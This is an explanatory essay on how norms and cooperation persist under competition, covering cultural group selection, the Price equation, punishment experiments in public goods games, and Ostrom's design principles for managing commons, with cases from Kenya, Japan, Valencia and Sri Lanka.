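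If all ten build wide, five mistakes in the same round are enough to tip them to narrow, which happens about once in 16,000 rounds. If all ten build narrow, it takes seven mistakes to tip them back, which happens about once in 12 million. Over a very long time, the builders will therefore use narrow track in about 99.9% of rounds, although they would all earn more if they all used wide. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached a similar conclusion for populations in which such mistakes never stop. In games like this one, random mistakes leave the group most of the time with the convention that is safer to follow when you are unsure what others will do, even if another convention would be better for everyone.

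These waiting times grow very quickly with the size of the group. Twenty builders would leave wide track about once in five million rounds. In a large society, something else may change the payoffs before such an accident happens.

A committed minority can bring about a change much sooner. If three of the ten builders use wide track whatever the others do, only four of the other seven need to make a mistake, and the group leaves narrow track after about 5,000 rounds on average instead of 12 million. With five committed builders, it takes about 44 rounds. A minority committed to the worse convention would speed up a switch to it in the same way.

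Where people punish, the severity of the punishment determines how large a minority must break the norm before others gain by joining it. Suppose some owners on the lake announce that they will neither filter nor punish, and nobody is punished for failing to punish. If every other owner fines each of them 30 cents, and each fine costs 10 cents to impose, two such owners are enough. A third who joins them saves $299 on the filter and 20 cents on punishing the first two, but is fined only $299.10 by the other 997 owners. If the fine and its cost both double, the minority must reach 376 owners before others gain by joining.

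Those numbers are the same whether the rule protects the lake or wastes the fish. The first member to rebel loses the most. With the doubled fine, she gives up $599.40 a month to save $299, and she does better only as others follow her. A norm that every member dislikes can therefore last until some of them are willing to lose money for a while, or until enough of them can arrange to stop on the same day.

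## Does competition between groups favour cooperative norms?

Competition between groups might explain why so many lasting norms are useful. Punishment can't explain this, because it can hold almost any norm in place. Suppose there are a hundred lakes like Alexander's. On some, the owners punish anyone who doesn't filter, and each farm earns about $700 a month. On the others, everyone pollutes and earns nothing. Owners on the polluted lakes go bankrupt, move to a clean lake or adopt its rules, so filtering spreads from lake to lake even though no owner has become less selfish.

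Cultural group selection happens when norms spread because the groups that hold them grow, win conflicts, attract members or inspire imitation. Charles Darwin proposed an early version in *The Descent of Man*, arguing that a tribe whose members were always ready to help each other would defeat most other tribes. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues defended the modern version in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016). Their theory is the main reply to the view that competition erodes every shared value. Competition between groups can strengthen cooperation if it outweighs the competition between individuals that weakens it.

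### Falling in every group but rising overall

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 people, with 80 cooperators in A and 20 in B. The average number of successors (children or imitators) each person leaves is one plus the share of cooperators in their group. Cooperators leave 0.1 fewer because they give something up to cooperate. In group A, a cooperator therefore leaves 1.7 successors on average and anyone else leaves 1.8. In group B, the figures are 1.1 and 1.2.

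| | Cooperators | Others | Cooperators' successors | Others' successors | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 80 | 20 | 136 | 36 | 80% → 79.1% |
| **Group B** | 20 | 80 | 22 | 96 | 20% → 18.6% |
| **Both** | 100 | 100 | 158 | 132 | 50% → 54.5% |

Cooperators lose ground inside both groups, but their overall share rises because group A grows by 72% and group B by only 18%.

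An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. For two levels, it can take this form:

*w*Δ*p* = *β*₁*V*₁ + *β*₂*V*₂

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, Δ*p* is the change in that share, and *w* is the average number of successors. *V*₁ measures how much the groups differ from each other (the variance between groups), and *V*₂ how much people differ within their groups. *β*₁ is the advantage of a group made up entirely of cooperators over a group with none, and *β*₂ is the advantage of a cooperator over other members of the same group, which is negative when cooperation is costly. In the example,

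1.45 × Δ*p* = 0.9 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.065, so Δ*p* ≈ 0.045.

If both groups had started with 50 cooperators, *V*₁ would have been zero, and the share of cooperators would have fallen to 48.3%.

Let *c* be what a cooperator gives up and *b* the total benefit she brings to her group, which are 0.1 and 1 in the example. Let *F* be the share of all the variation that lies between groups, *V*₁/(*V*₁ + *V*₂). Cooperation gains overall if (*b* − *c*)*V*₁ is greater than *cV*₂, which simplifies to

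*F* > *c*/*b*.

In *Why cultural distance can promote*, Beheim and Bell (2024) credit this condition to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, better known for explaining why animals help their relatives. *Price's equation made clear* explains that selection among relatives and selection among groups are different ways of describing the same process, and that biologists' decades-long argument about them had little substance.

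In the example, *F* is 0.36, well above the *c*/*b* of 0.1, so cooperation spreads at first. But if the two groups keep growing by the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 69% after seven or eight rounds and then declines, because by then nearly everyone belongs to group A, where the share of cooperators is slowly falling. Selection between groups can preserve costly cooperation only if something keeps the groups different.

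### Why norms differ where genes don't

Migration usually prevents this for genes. Suppose cooperation is genetic and, in each generation, one in twenty members of each group swaps places with a member of the other group. Migration alone would reduce *F* from 0.36 to below the threshold of 0.1 within seven generations.

Suppose people learn whether to cooperate. After one round of swaps, 77% of group A cooperate. If each young person then copies the majority of three randomly chosen members of their group, the share rises to about 87% in group A and falls to about 13% in group B. The groups end up more different than they were before anyone moved. Punishment has a similar effect, because an owner who moves to a clean lake soon learns to run a filter.

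Conquest can also spread norms without spreading genes. Smith's *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) discusses the Nuer, an East African people who expanded at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer killed some Dinka, but many others joined them. When victors absorb the people they defeat, the two populations mix genetically, but the victors' customs take over. MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups more* (2009) quotes a study by Bell, Richerson and McElreath, who argue that selection on culture can therefore be powerful "precisely when genetic selection at the group level is weakest".

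Bell and his co-authors compared answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, with earlier genetic data. Between neighbouring societies, *F* was about ten times higher for culture than for genes. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) reports measurements of 49 norms among herders in northern Kenya and estimates collected from other research. The last column below applies the condition *F* > *c*/*b* to its figures.

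| | *F* | How many times its cost a cooperative act must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Genes, 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Congo** | at most 0.002 | at least 500 |
| **Norms, clans and territorial sections in Kenya** | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| **Norms, four ethnic groups in Kenya** | 0.087 to 0.215 | 4.7 to 11.5 |
| **Survey answers, pairs of countries** | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 |

Few acts benefit others five hundred times as much as they harm the person acting, but for many acts the ratio is five or ten. However, Richerson and colleagues found that the share of cultural variation lying between groups was above 60% for some traits, while for cultural norms it may be only 1 to 2% between ethnic groups within the same country.

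For the fish farms to pass this test, *F* would have to be above 0.3, because a filter costs $300 and brings the farms $1,000 in total. No value in the table is that high. Without punishment, each owner who ran a filter would lose $299 a month, and competition between lakes would probably not be enough to keep the filters running. Punishment makes filtering the cheaper choice for anyone on a clean lake, so competition between lakes then has to overcome only the small amount that owners save by not punishing.

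The condition also assumes that the disadvantage to an individual of cooperating is the same however many others cooperate, which is rarely true of norms. Someone who jumps a queue angers people where queuing is usual, but not where everyone pushes. Beheim and Bell show that when payoffs depend on how common a behaviour is, larger differences between groups can either help or hinder a norm that benefits the group. The table therefore shows that cultural group selection is much more plausible than genetic group selection, but not how strong cultural group selection is in any particular case.

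### A simulation with 128 groups

In 2003, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson simulated punishment and group competition together. *Model 11*, an online tutorial, rebuilds their simulation with the original settings.

At first, members of one of 128 groups all contribute and punish, while members of the other 127 do neither. Everyone starts each period with a payoff of 1. Contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.2, and people who mean to contribute forget 2% of the time. For each person who didn't contribute, each punisher in a group of *n* people then gives up 0.2/*n* to lower that person's payoff by 0.8/*n*. Next, everyone compares payoffs with somebody else, who belongs to another group 1% of the time, and is more likely to copy that person if they did better. People also change their behaviour at random 1% of the time, which introduces some who contribute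 but don't punish.

Contributions help a group only by making it more likely to win conflicts. In each period, the 128 groups form 64 random pairs, and each pair has a 1.5% chance of a contest, the rate in the original study, based on estimates for small-scale societies. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win. If a tenth of one group and half of the other defect, the first group wins 70% of the time. The losing group then becomes a copy of the winner.

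The tutorial ran each version once for 2,000 periods and averaged the share of people who contributed or punished over the second half.

| | Share who cooperate |
|---|---|
| **Groups of 4** | 84% |
| **Groups of 32** | 70% |
| **Groups of 32, no punishment** | 10% |
| **Groups of 32, no contests** | 16% |
| **Groups of 32, five times as much contact between groups** | 42% |

Chance affects single runs, but the original study averaged ten runs for each setting and found the same general pattern in groups of up to 256. Cooperation became less common as groups grew, and frequent contests slowed the decline.

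Neither punishment nor group competition does much to sustain cooperation without the other. Contests alone fail because contributing always lowers a member's payoff by 0.2, however many others contribute. In a group without punishers, a contributor who compares herself with a defector has a 56% chance of copying him, where 50% would mean no preference. Contests are too rare to reverse this constant bias towards defection.

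Punishing is different because, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, punishers lose little by it once defectors are rare. A lone punisher among 31 defectors loses about 0.19 each period by punishing. If the other 31 members all mean to contribute, together they forget about 0.6 times a period, and she loses about 0.004. A punisher who compares herself with someone who contributes without punishing then has a 50.1% chance of copying them. These second-order free riders still do better than punishers, but their advantage is about a fiftieth of what a defector gains in a group without punishers, and occasional contests can make up for it.

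The simulation's result for contact between groups is less encouraging, because people who look beyond their own group often see a defector who is doing well. Cooperation may therefore fare worse when everyone can watch everyone else, unless people copy what makes other groups successful and not just what makes individuals rich.

### Centuries or decades

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinction in New Guinea to estimate how quickly this kind of selection could work. Smith reports their 1995 finding that a cultural trait would probably need more than 500 years to spread through conflict between groups.

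The simulation's settings lead to a similar result. Suppose that a group of cooperators always beats a group of defectors, and that nothing changes inside the groups. The share of cooperative groups, *q*, then grows by about 0.015 × *q*(1 − *q*) per period. Starting from one group in 128, cooperative groups reach half the total after about 320 periods and nine-tenths after about 470. If a period is a year, cooperation takes centuries to spread. New York, by contrast, abandoned its cap on corporate capital within a few years of losing companies to New Jersey, and careless firms with a ten-point growth advantage took only 24 years to catch up with careful ones.

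Cooperative norms can also spread without conquest, when people copy a more successful neighbouring group. Boyd and Richerson modelled this in 2002, and it can be much faster. If each group in the previous calculation had a 10% chance per period of looking at another group and adopting its norm if it was better, cooperative groups would make up 90% of the total in about 70 periods. Migration can help too, because people who leave a badly run group for a better one weaken the first and may push its leaders to reform.

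Norms are harder to copy than tools. Handley and Mathew imagine one population that forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same rule, and another that forbids stealing only from relatives. A herder in the second population who admires the first can't get its benefits by changing only his own behaviour, because his neighbours would still steal from him. He has to move, or enough people have to switch together. Richerson and colleagues suggest that copying works best when influential people adopt the foreign practice first, since others are more likely to follow them.

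### Herders and firms

The Kenyan study tested whether people cooperate more with groups whose norms resemble their own, as cultural group selection predicts. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd livestock on neighbouring land, compete for pasture and water, and sometimes raid each other. Handley and Mathew presented members of nine clans with 16 imaginary situations. In one, they asked whether someone should help an injured stranger reach hospital, and they varied the stranger's group.

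Cooperation fell steeply with cultural distance. When *F*, the measure of this distance, rose from 0.05 to 0.15 between two groups, the predicted chance that someone would endorse helping fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding mattered most, which fits a theory in which groups prosper by winning conflicts.

Other explanations could produce the same pattern. Cultural and geographic distance were strongly correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to separate, although geographic distance had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for culture. Norms about raiding were less closely tied to geography (0.63), which makes the finding about them more convincing. People may also cooperate with groups like their own because shared rules make dealings easier. Handley and Mathew reply that this would not stop anyone from stealing or refusing help in situations like the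 ones they studied, where a person gains by doing so even if the other person cooperates.

The Rendille were an exception. They were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although that clan was culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that the elders may have arrived at this norm through discussion. If so, people can negotiate a useful norm without selection between groups.

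Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele studied modern workplaces and found that stronger competition between firms caused more cooperation inside them. Handley and Mathew consider this the most direct support for the theory so far. It is compatible with Huber and colleagues' finding that competition slightly reduces moral behaviour on average, since most of the designs they describe set individuals against each other. But workers may also cooperate more because they fear for their jobs. Selection would explain the result only if cooperative firms survived, grew or attracted imitators more often than others.

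### Cooperation without group selection

Max Krasnow and his co-authors doubt that group cooperation requires group selection. In most models, punishment only makes defectors poorer. In the simulation in their 2015 paper, *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, it also leads defectors to cooperate, so punishing can benefit the punisher.

Each simulated person inherits a probability of cooperating and a probability of punishing a free rider. A cooperator loses 1 and gives every member of the group, including herself, a benefit of between 0.2 and 1. A punisher loses 1 and her target loses 0.9, and from then on the target cooperates whenever that punisher is present. If the benefit is 0.8, the punisher recovers her loss after meeting the reformed free rider twice. The simulated people can expect to meet each other between 16 and 100 more times, so punishers usually gain more than they lose.

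Over 10,000 generations, populations evolved a lot of cooperation with only modest punishment. In groups of 20 with a benefit of 0.8, more than 90% of people cooperated, although people punished only about 10% of the free riders they met. Such low rates are enough because many people have a chance to punish the same free rider. If each member of a group of 25 has a 10% chance of punishing a free rider, the chance that at least one of them does is about 90%. When people could not remember who had punished them, both punishment and cooperation almost disappeared.

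In the simulation, groups of up to 25 can sustain cooperation without competing with other groups, but its assumptions favour cooperation. In a group of 20 with a benefit of 0.8, a cooperator who gives up 1 produces 16 in total and gets 0.8 back, so she loses only 0.2. A single punisher can make free riding unprofitable by taking 0.9 from the free rider, whereas on Alexander's lake almost all the owners have to punish to make polluting unprofitable. The simulation also leaves out people who punish cooperators, which was McCabe's objection to the 2010 model of coordinated punishment.

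Krasnow and his co-authors have a good explanation for cooperation in hunting parties and over shared wells, but a weaker one for cooperation in a large society. Richerson and colleagues accept that kinship, reputation and reciprocity all support cooperation, but dispute that these are enough to explain it among thousands of mostly unrelated people.

### Is a plausible mechanism the right one?

Richerson and colleagues (2016) gather evidence that cultural traits, including norms, pass down the generations, and that groups differ enough in these traits for the differences to affect which groups succeed. For example, a study of 277 African societies found that family and kinship customs tended to follow lines of descent between languages, as they should if people inherit them from earlier generations. Another study found that the area over which a language is spoken depends more on its speakers'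 political complexity than on any other factor tested.

Sceptics replied that the burden of proof lies with the theory's defenders. Showing that selection between groups could operate does not show that it produced any particular norm. A village may have a good rule for sharing water because villages with bad rules failed, or because its farmers met and thought of a better one. Richerson and his co-authors partly concede this. They call the pattern of descent necessary but not sufficient evidence, and say they can't yet estimate precisely how much cultural group selection contributed.

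*Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, a reply to commentators, restates the argument that selection between groups must occur if groups vary, the variation is heritable, and it affects which groups succeed. The reply adds that most commentators agreed such selection had played some role in human evolution. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how large that role was, and selection between groups could have been much weaker than deliberate reform.

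Smith (2020) makes the most detailed criticism. He thinks it almost undeniable that some groups have expanded at the expense of others because of their culture, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers, but he questions the psychology that is supposed to keep groups different. In experiments on cooperation, people who learn from others mostly copy those who earn the most, which often makes them more selfish. Evidence that they copy the majority is weak. People do punish those who break norms, but they seem to do so selectively, when it is likely to bring them more cooperation later.

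Stated norms are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. Most measurements of cultural difference rely on what people say, so these measurements may overstate how differently groups behave.

Smith also argues that norms change too quickly for the theory. Cooperation among foragers can change within a generation, while selection through conflict takes centuries. In the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, people who were exhausting their fish stocks in the 1970s arrived at new rules after about ten years of trial and error, without copying a more successful village. Smith cites a survey of 60 cultures, which found that people everywhere tend to approve of much the same things, including bravery, returning favours and helping one's family and group, whereas we might expect more variety if punishment could stabilise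 any behaviour.

The evidence of uniformity is ambiguous, as Smith acknowledges, because groups with destructive norms may already have disappeared. The experiments on copying are a more serious problem because they undermine the versions of the theory in which conformity makes people sacrifice their own interests. Boyd has since put less weight on those versions. In a 2017 passage that Smith quotes, he says the theory concerns selection among groups whose different social arrangements are already stable, not the evolution of self-sacrifice. This version needs much less conformity, but it still needs punishment or some other incentive to keep each arrangement in place.

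Deliberate reform and group selection can also work together. Alanya's villagers designed their own rules, but whether other villages copy such rules may depend on how well the fishing goes. If so, people design the different rules, and competition between villages affects which ones last. Smith allows for this, though he thinks reformers can bring about much of the change in norms without competition between groups.

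### Loyalty and raiding

Competition between groups favours whatever makes one group do better than another, which may include harming the other. Suppose two groups of herders have 1,000 cattle each. One raids the other, takes 100 cattle and drives off another 100, which die. The total falls to 1,900 cattle, but the raiders' share rises from 50% to 58%. A norm that rewards raiders can spread this way even though it makes the two groups poorer overall.

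A norm that demands great sacrifice from a group's members may also harm its neighbours. Handley and Mathew report that Turkana men who show cowardice during a cattle raid may face beatings and fines from others their own age. Courage in a raid is a form of cooperation among the raiders, but it helps them steal from their neighbours. According to Beheim and Bell, other researchers have argued that large cultural differences between groups encourage norms that favour war, because victory spreads the winners' customs.

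War probably doesn't fully explain human cooperation. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* notes that theories based on war usually assume that conflict between human groups is uniquely intense, and that similarities between humans and chimpanzees cast doubt on that assumption. Groups can also compete without fighting. Beheim and Bell suggest that where groups depend on each other for trade or for help after a bad harvest, selection may favour generosity towards outsiders. That would fit Enke's finding that societies with more trade put more weight on universal values. Groups can also improve by copying each other's successes, without taking anything from each other.

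The companies and governments in a race to the bottom are groups too. Competition between farms on the same lake favours those whose crews work well together, but it doesn't protect the water, and a loyal crew may help its farm dump waste without getting caught. Group selection can favour filters only if the farms on each lake compete as a group against those on other lakes, and enough clean lakes remain to replace those that fail.

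## Can people build institutions that protect norms under competition?

Deliberate reform, as in the fishing village of Alanya, can be much faster than selection between groups, because people can start using an institution as soon as they agree on it. But they must accept rules that will bind them too, and someone has to enforce them. Economists have tested in laboratories whether people will accept and enforce such rules, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had done so for centuries.

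### The public goods game

Most of the laboratory work uses the public goods game. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens, worth real money, and decide separately how many to put into a shared project. The experimenters increase the total by 60% and divide it equally among the four, whatever each contributed. A person therefore gets back only 0.4 tokens from each token they put in.

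If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one person contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that person gets 44 and the others get 24 each. This is a social dilemma like the one on Alexander's lake, with a smaller group.

Many experiments add a second stage in which players see what the others contributed and can pay one token to deduct three from another player. The free rider in the example gained 12 tokens by contributing nothing, so his three partners can cancel that gain by spending four tokens between them.

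### Choosing to be punished

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran an experiment that let people decide whether they wanted such punishment. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, describes that experiment and a repetition of it in seven European cities.

In the original experiment, seven sets of 12 people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone joined one of two groups. Members could reward or punish each other in only one of the groups. Each group's project paid only that group's members.

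| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Share who chose it, round 1** | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| **Average contribution, round 1** | 12.96 | 7.17 |
| **Average earnings, round 1** | 39.20 | 44.30 |
| **Share who chose it, round 30** | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| **Average contribution, round 30** | 19.29 | 3.21 |
| **Average earnings, round 30** | 51.39 | 41.93 |

Punishment explains why the sanctioning group earned less at first. Everyone received 40 tokens a round, 20 for each stage, and each token contributed added 0.6 to the group's total. With average contributions of 12.96 tokens, members would have earned about 47.8 each without punishment, so punishment must have reduced earnings by about 8.6 tokens per person. By the last round the loss was only about 0.2, because hardly anyone gave the others a reason to punish. After the fifth round, the sanctioning group earned more on average,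 and people could see both groups' average results before choosing which to join. Only about a fifth of its high contributors punished low contributors, so second-order free riding was common, but this did not reduce cooperation.

The repetition involved 1,008 people across the seven cities. In five of them, the sanctioning group again attracted at least three-quarters of the participants by the end, and its members contributed and earned more. The exceptions were Oxford and Warsaw, where members of the sanctioning group did not clearly earn more. In Oxford, only 63.9% of participants ended up in that group. In the first round, 53% to 69% of participants in each city chose sanctions, so the initial reluctance was mostly absent.

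Leaving the sanctioning group meant giving up its benefits, but a farm that leaves the pact on Alexander's lake still gets the cleaner water. The experiment shows that people will move to an institution that makes them cooperate when outsiders can't share in what its members produce, but it provides much less evidence about cases where outsiders can.

### Punishing the people who contribute

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-person game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

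| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Riyadh** | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no clear difference in the other five. In some cities, people punished those who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and his co-authors call this antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities where it was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

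Revenge is one likely motive. People who lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on punishing contributors in the next, although they didn't know who had punished them. Others may have resented contributors for making them look bad, or wanted to finish ahead of them, since punishing took three tokens from the target and only one from the punisher.

These results suggest that sanctions don't naturally support good norms. The gap in average contributions between the most and least cooperative cities was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. We would expect something like this from Boyd and Richerson's models, in which punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. McCabe's objection to the 2010 model, that defectors can punish too, also holds for real people.

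Antisocial punishment was less common in countries with strong norms of civic cooperation and in those with a strong rule of law, meaning courts, police and contracts that people can rely on. The researchers measured civic norms by how firmly a country's people condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Students from countries with stronger civic norms also punished free riders more. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy as well, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit this pattern.

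These correlations come from a small number of places, and the influence could run in either direction. People may learn from living with good courts that revenge is unnecessary, or courts may work well only where people are not inclined to take revenge. Freedom to choose a group may also matter. Istanbul had the sixth-highest level of antisocial punishment of the 16 cities, yet Lo Iacono and colleagues cite a later experiment in Turkey that broadly confirmed that people move to sanctioning groups. Perhaps the first to join are people who expect to use punishment well, or perhaps it helps that members can leave a group where others misuse it.

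### Paying an inspector

Herrmann and his co-authors think antisocial punishment helps explain why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state. In experiments by the economist Ernst Fehr and a colleague, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided whom to punish.

Having one person do the punishing can also save a lot of work. On the lake, at least 997 owners have to fine a polluter 30 cents each to make polluting unprofitable, and every one of them needs to know who polluted. If checking a filter takes five minutes and each owner checks all the others once a month, they would spend about 83,000 hours a month in total. One inspector could do the job in 83 hours, which at $36 an hour comes to $3 per owner each month, and a single $300 fine would deter pollution.

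The inspector also makes second-order free riding easier to detect and punish. It is hard to find out who failed to punish a polluter, but an account book shows who hasn't paid $3, and the owners can fine that person too. One disadvantage is that the owners must pay the inspector even in months when nobody pollutes. Individual punishers spend no money in those months, though they still have to keep watch.

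An owner gains by voting for the inspector because the rule also binds the other 999 owners. The owner gives up the chance to pollute while everyone else filters, but without an inspector the others would soon stop filtering. The realistic choice is therefore between earning $697 with an inspector and nothing without one.

This doesn't guarantee that anyone will create the institution. Somebody has to draft the rules and persuade the rest, and people who did none of that work benefit just as much. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom calls this a second social dilemma on top of the first. The inspector might also take a bribe. A polluter saves $299 a month, so he could offer far more than the $3 he pays in dues. The owners need some way to watch the inspector.

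### Detectives on horseback

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) examined how communities had themselves kept overuse from ruining shared resources such as pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Many economists had assumed that such resources needed either private owners or government control.

The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three mountain villages in Japan. Between 1600 and 1867, thousands of Japanese villages together managed about 12 million hectares of forest and meadow in common, where villagers gathered timber, thatch, firewood and animal fodder. Rights belonged to households, so a large family got no more than a small one, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission.

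The village headman announced when people could begin to harvest each product. In one village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder when the temple bell rang. Afterwards they tied the dried grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them, so no one gained by cutting faster or making one bundle bigger.

Because the mountain was closed outside the harvest periods, a guard could recognise a rule-breaker without measuring anything. Most of the villages hired "detectives", who patrolled every day on horseback in pairs. In some places the job was prestigious, and in others all the eligible men took turns. A detective who caught an occasional offender could demand cash and sake and keep them. The offender also lost what he had gathered and had to pay the village to get his tools and horse back. For the worst offences, the village could refuse to deal with someone or banish him.

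The villages could sometimes enforce these rules leniently without the rules breaking down. One detective found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables before opening day. They thought the headman had set the date too late and that they would lose their crops. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in another village stole wood at night. The inspectors said nothing because they believed people were desperate and that it would not last. Nobody retaliated by abandoning the rules altogether, as the fish farmers threatened to, and the commons survived.

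Ostrom thinks a small first penalty works mainly by informing people. The offender learns that others are watching, and everyone else learns that guards catch cheats. A heavy fine on someone in trouble might only make him resent the rules. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by assigning mild penalties to some villages and harsh ones to others.

### Cheap ways to watch each other

Good rules can make monitoring nearly effortless. Farmers along the canals of Valencia in Spain have taken turns drawing water for centuries. The next farmer waits at his gate and can see if the one before him takes too long, while the farmer finishing his turn can see if the next one starts early. Alanya's fishers take turns at the fishing sites, which has the same effect.

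Ostrom used records from Castellón, which had a similar system, to estimate how well people obeyed the rules. Officials there recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. The records show about 200 thefts a year, which is less than 1% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have stolen water at only about 3% of their chances.

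According to Ostrom, people in these communities commit to following the rules, except in an emergency, as long as most others do. This gives each person a selfish reason to monitor the others, because she needs to know whether obeying still makes sense. Monitoring therefore benefits her even if she catches nobody, a benefit that the models of second-order free riding leave out.

### Eight principles

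Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the successful communities shared, but their rules were too different. She then looked for more general features and proposed eight.

| Principle | An example |
|---|---|
| **The resource and its users have clear boundaries** | Japanese villages kept a list of the households with rights |
| **Rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more** | In Törbel, Switzerland, owners usually work on the shared pasture in proportion to the cattle they send |
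| **Most users can take part in changing the rules** | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes |
| **Monitors are users, or answer to them** | Valencia's farmers elect the head of each canal, who must farm land on it |
| **Penalties start small and increase** | Japanese offenders might pay in sake at first and face banishment later |
| **People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply** | Valencia's water court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, without lawyers |
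| **Governments accept the users' right to organise** | Swiss authorities recognise the villages' pasture rules |
| **Large systems have several layers** | Valencia's seven canals run themselves, and their heads meet to plan for low water |

The fourth principle addresses corrupt inspectors. A canal head in Valencia who handled the water unfairly would do it in front of the farmers who could dismiss him.

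### Too many nets

The fishing village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka had some of these features and still failed. Its fishers launched half-mile-long nets from the beach, where there was room for only two at a time. An elaborate rotation gave every net a turn at the best places and times. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute over the order.

The fishers lacked a way to limit the number of nets. Eight people shared each net, so a village with 20 nets had 160 shares. If a man with one share died and his two sons divided it, each got 1/320 of the catch. If one son then joined seven other people in building a new net, there were 168 shares and each brother had a whole one. The new net nearly doubled what each brother received, but most of that gain came out of other people's catch.

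In 1933 the government limited the village to the 32 nets then in use, but it did not enforce the limit. A new road and an ice factory raised the demand for fresh fish, and prices quadrupled between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets, even though each added net reduced total profit. Officials agreed to a new limit of 77 in 1946, and it held fairly well until a businessman asked his member of parliament for help in 1964. He and a rival faction leader then added 24 nets, bringing the total to 108.

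The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the rotation before the new nets' turn came. In 1966 this led to a fight at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were used. By 1971 the average net went out only seven times a year.

Ostrom emphasises that the fishers understood the problem. They had kept a complicated rule working for decades, but they couldn't refuse newcomers who had friends in government. The cap was a national law, and the village had no power to enforce or replace it.

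### Later tests

Michael Cox reviewed 33 studies that compared the principles with other cases. Ostrom's 2009 chapter reports that 24 of them supported the principles moderately or strongly, four were neutral and five were negative, one of them strongly. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) extended the review to 91 studies and again found good support. According to the Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*, the 2010 review also split three of the principles in two, including the one about boundaries.

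Herders were one reason to reconsider the need for clear boundaries. In dry parts of Africa, herding groups often let each other use their pasture when the rain fails, so their territories overlap and the boundaries change with the season. Even when a boundary is clear on a map, the people living near it may not know about it. In one farming community beside Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80% of farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries.

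Most of this evidence comes from case studies, and a reviewer has to judge whether a community met a principle as broad as "rules suit local conditions". A community that is doing well for other reasons may also find it easier to hold meetings and settle disputes. A study of 130 forests in a dozen countries controlled for other factors. Local people with harvesting rights were more likely to monitor each other, and forests where they did so were in better condition. But a healthy forest also gives people more reason to guard it. The principles are best treated as describing what lasting institutions tend to have in common. Ostrom did not offer them to explain why some communities organise in the first place.

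The cases do refute the claim that users can never manage a shared resource without private ownership or an outside ruler. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) also cites large studies of forests and of irrigation in Nepal as evidence that governments don't always manage such resources better than users do.

### Outsiders and local elites

Restraint is pointless if outsiders can take whatever a group's members leave. The Max Planck Society's *The cultural evolution of collective property rights* describes a 2024 simulation by Jeffrey Andrews and colleagues in which conflict with outsiders over a resource damaged a group's management of it unless the group could enforce its boundaries. In other models, by contrast, conflict between groups strengthens cooperation within them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology adds that groups had to control access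 before they could develop sustainable rules for their own members. Once they did, competition between groups could help spread those rules. Mawelle fits this well, as its fishers had excellent rules for sharing the beach, but those rules could not protect them from newcomers.

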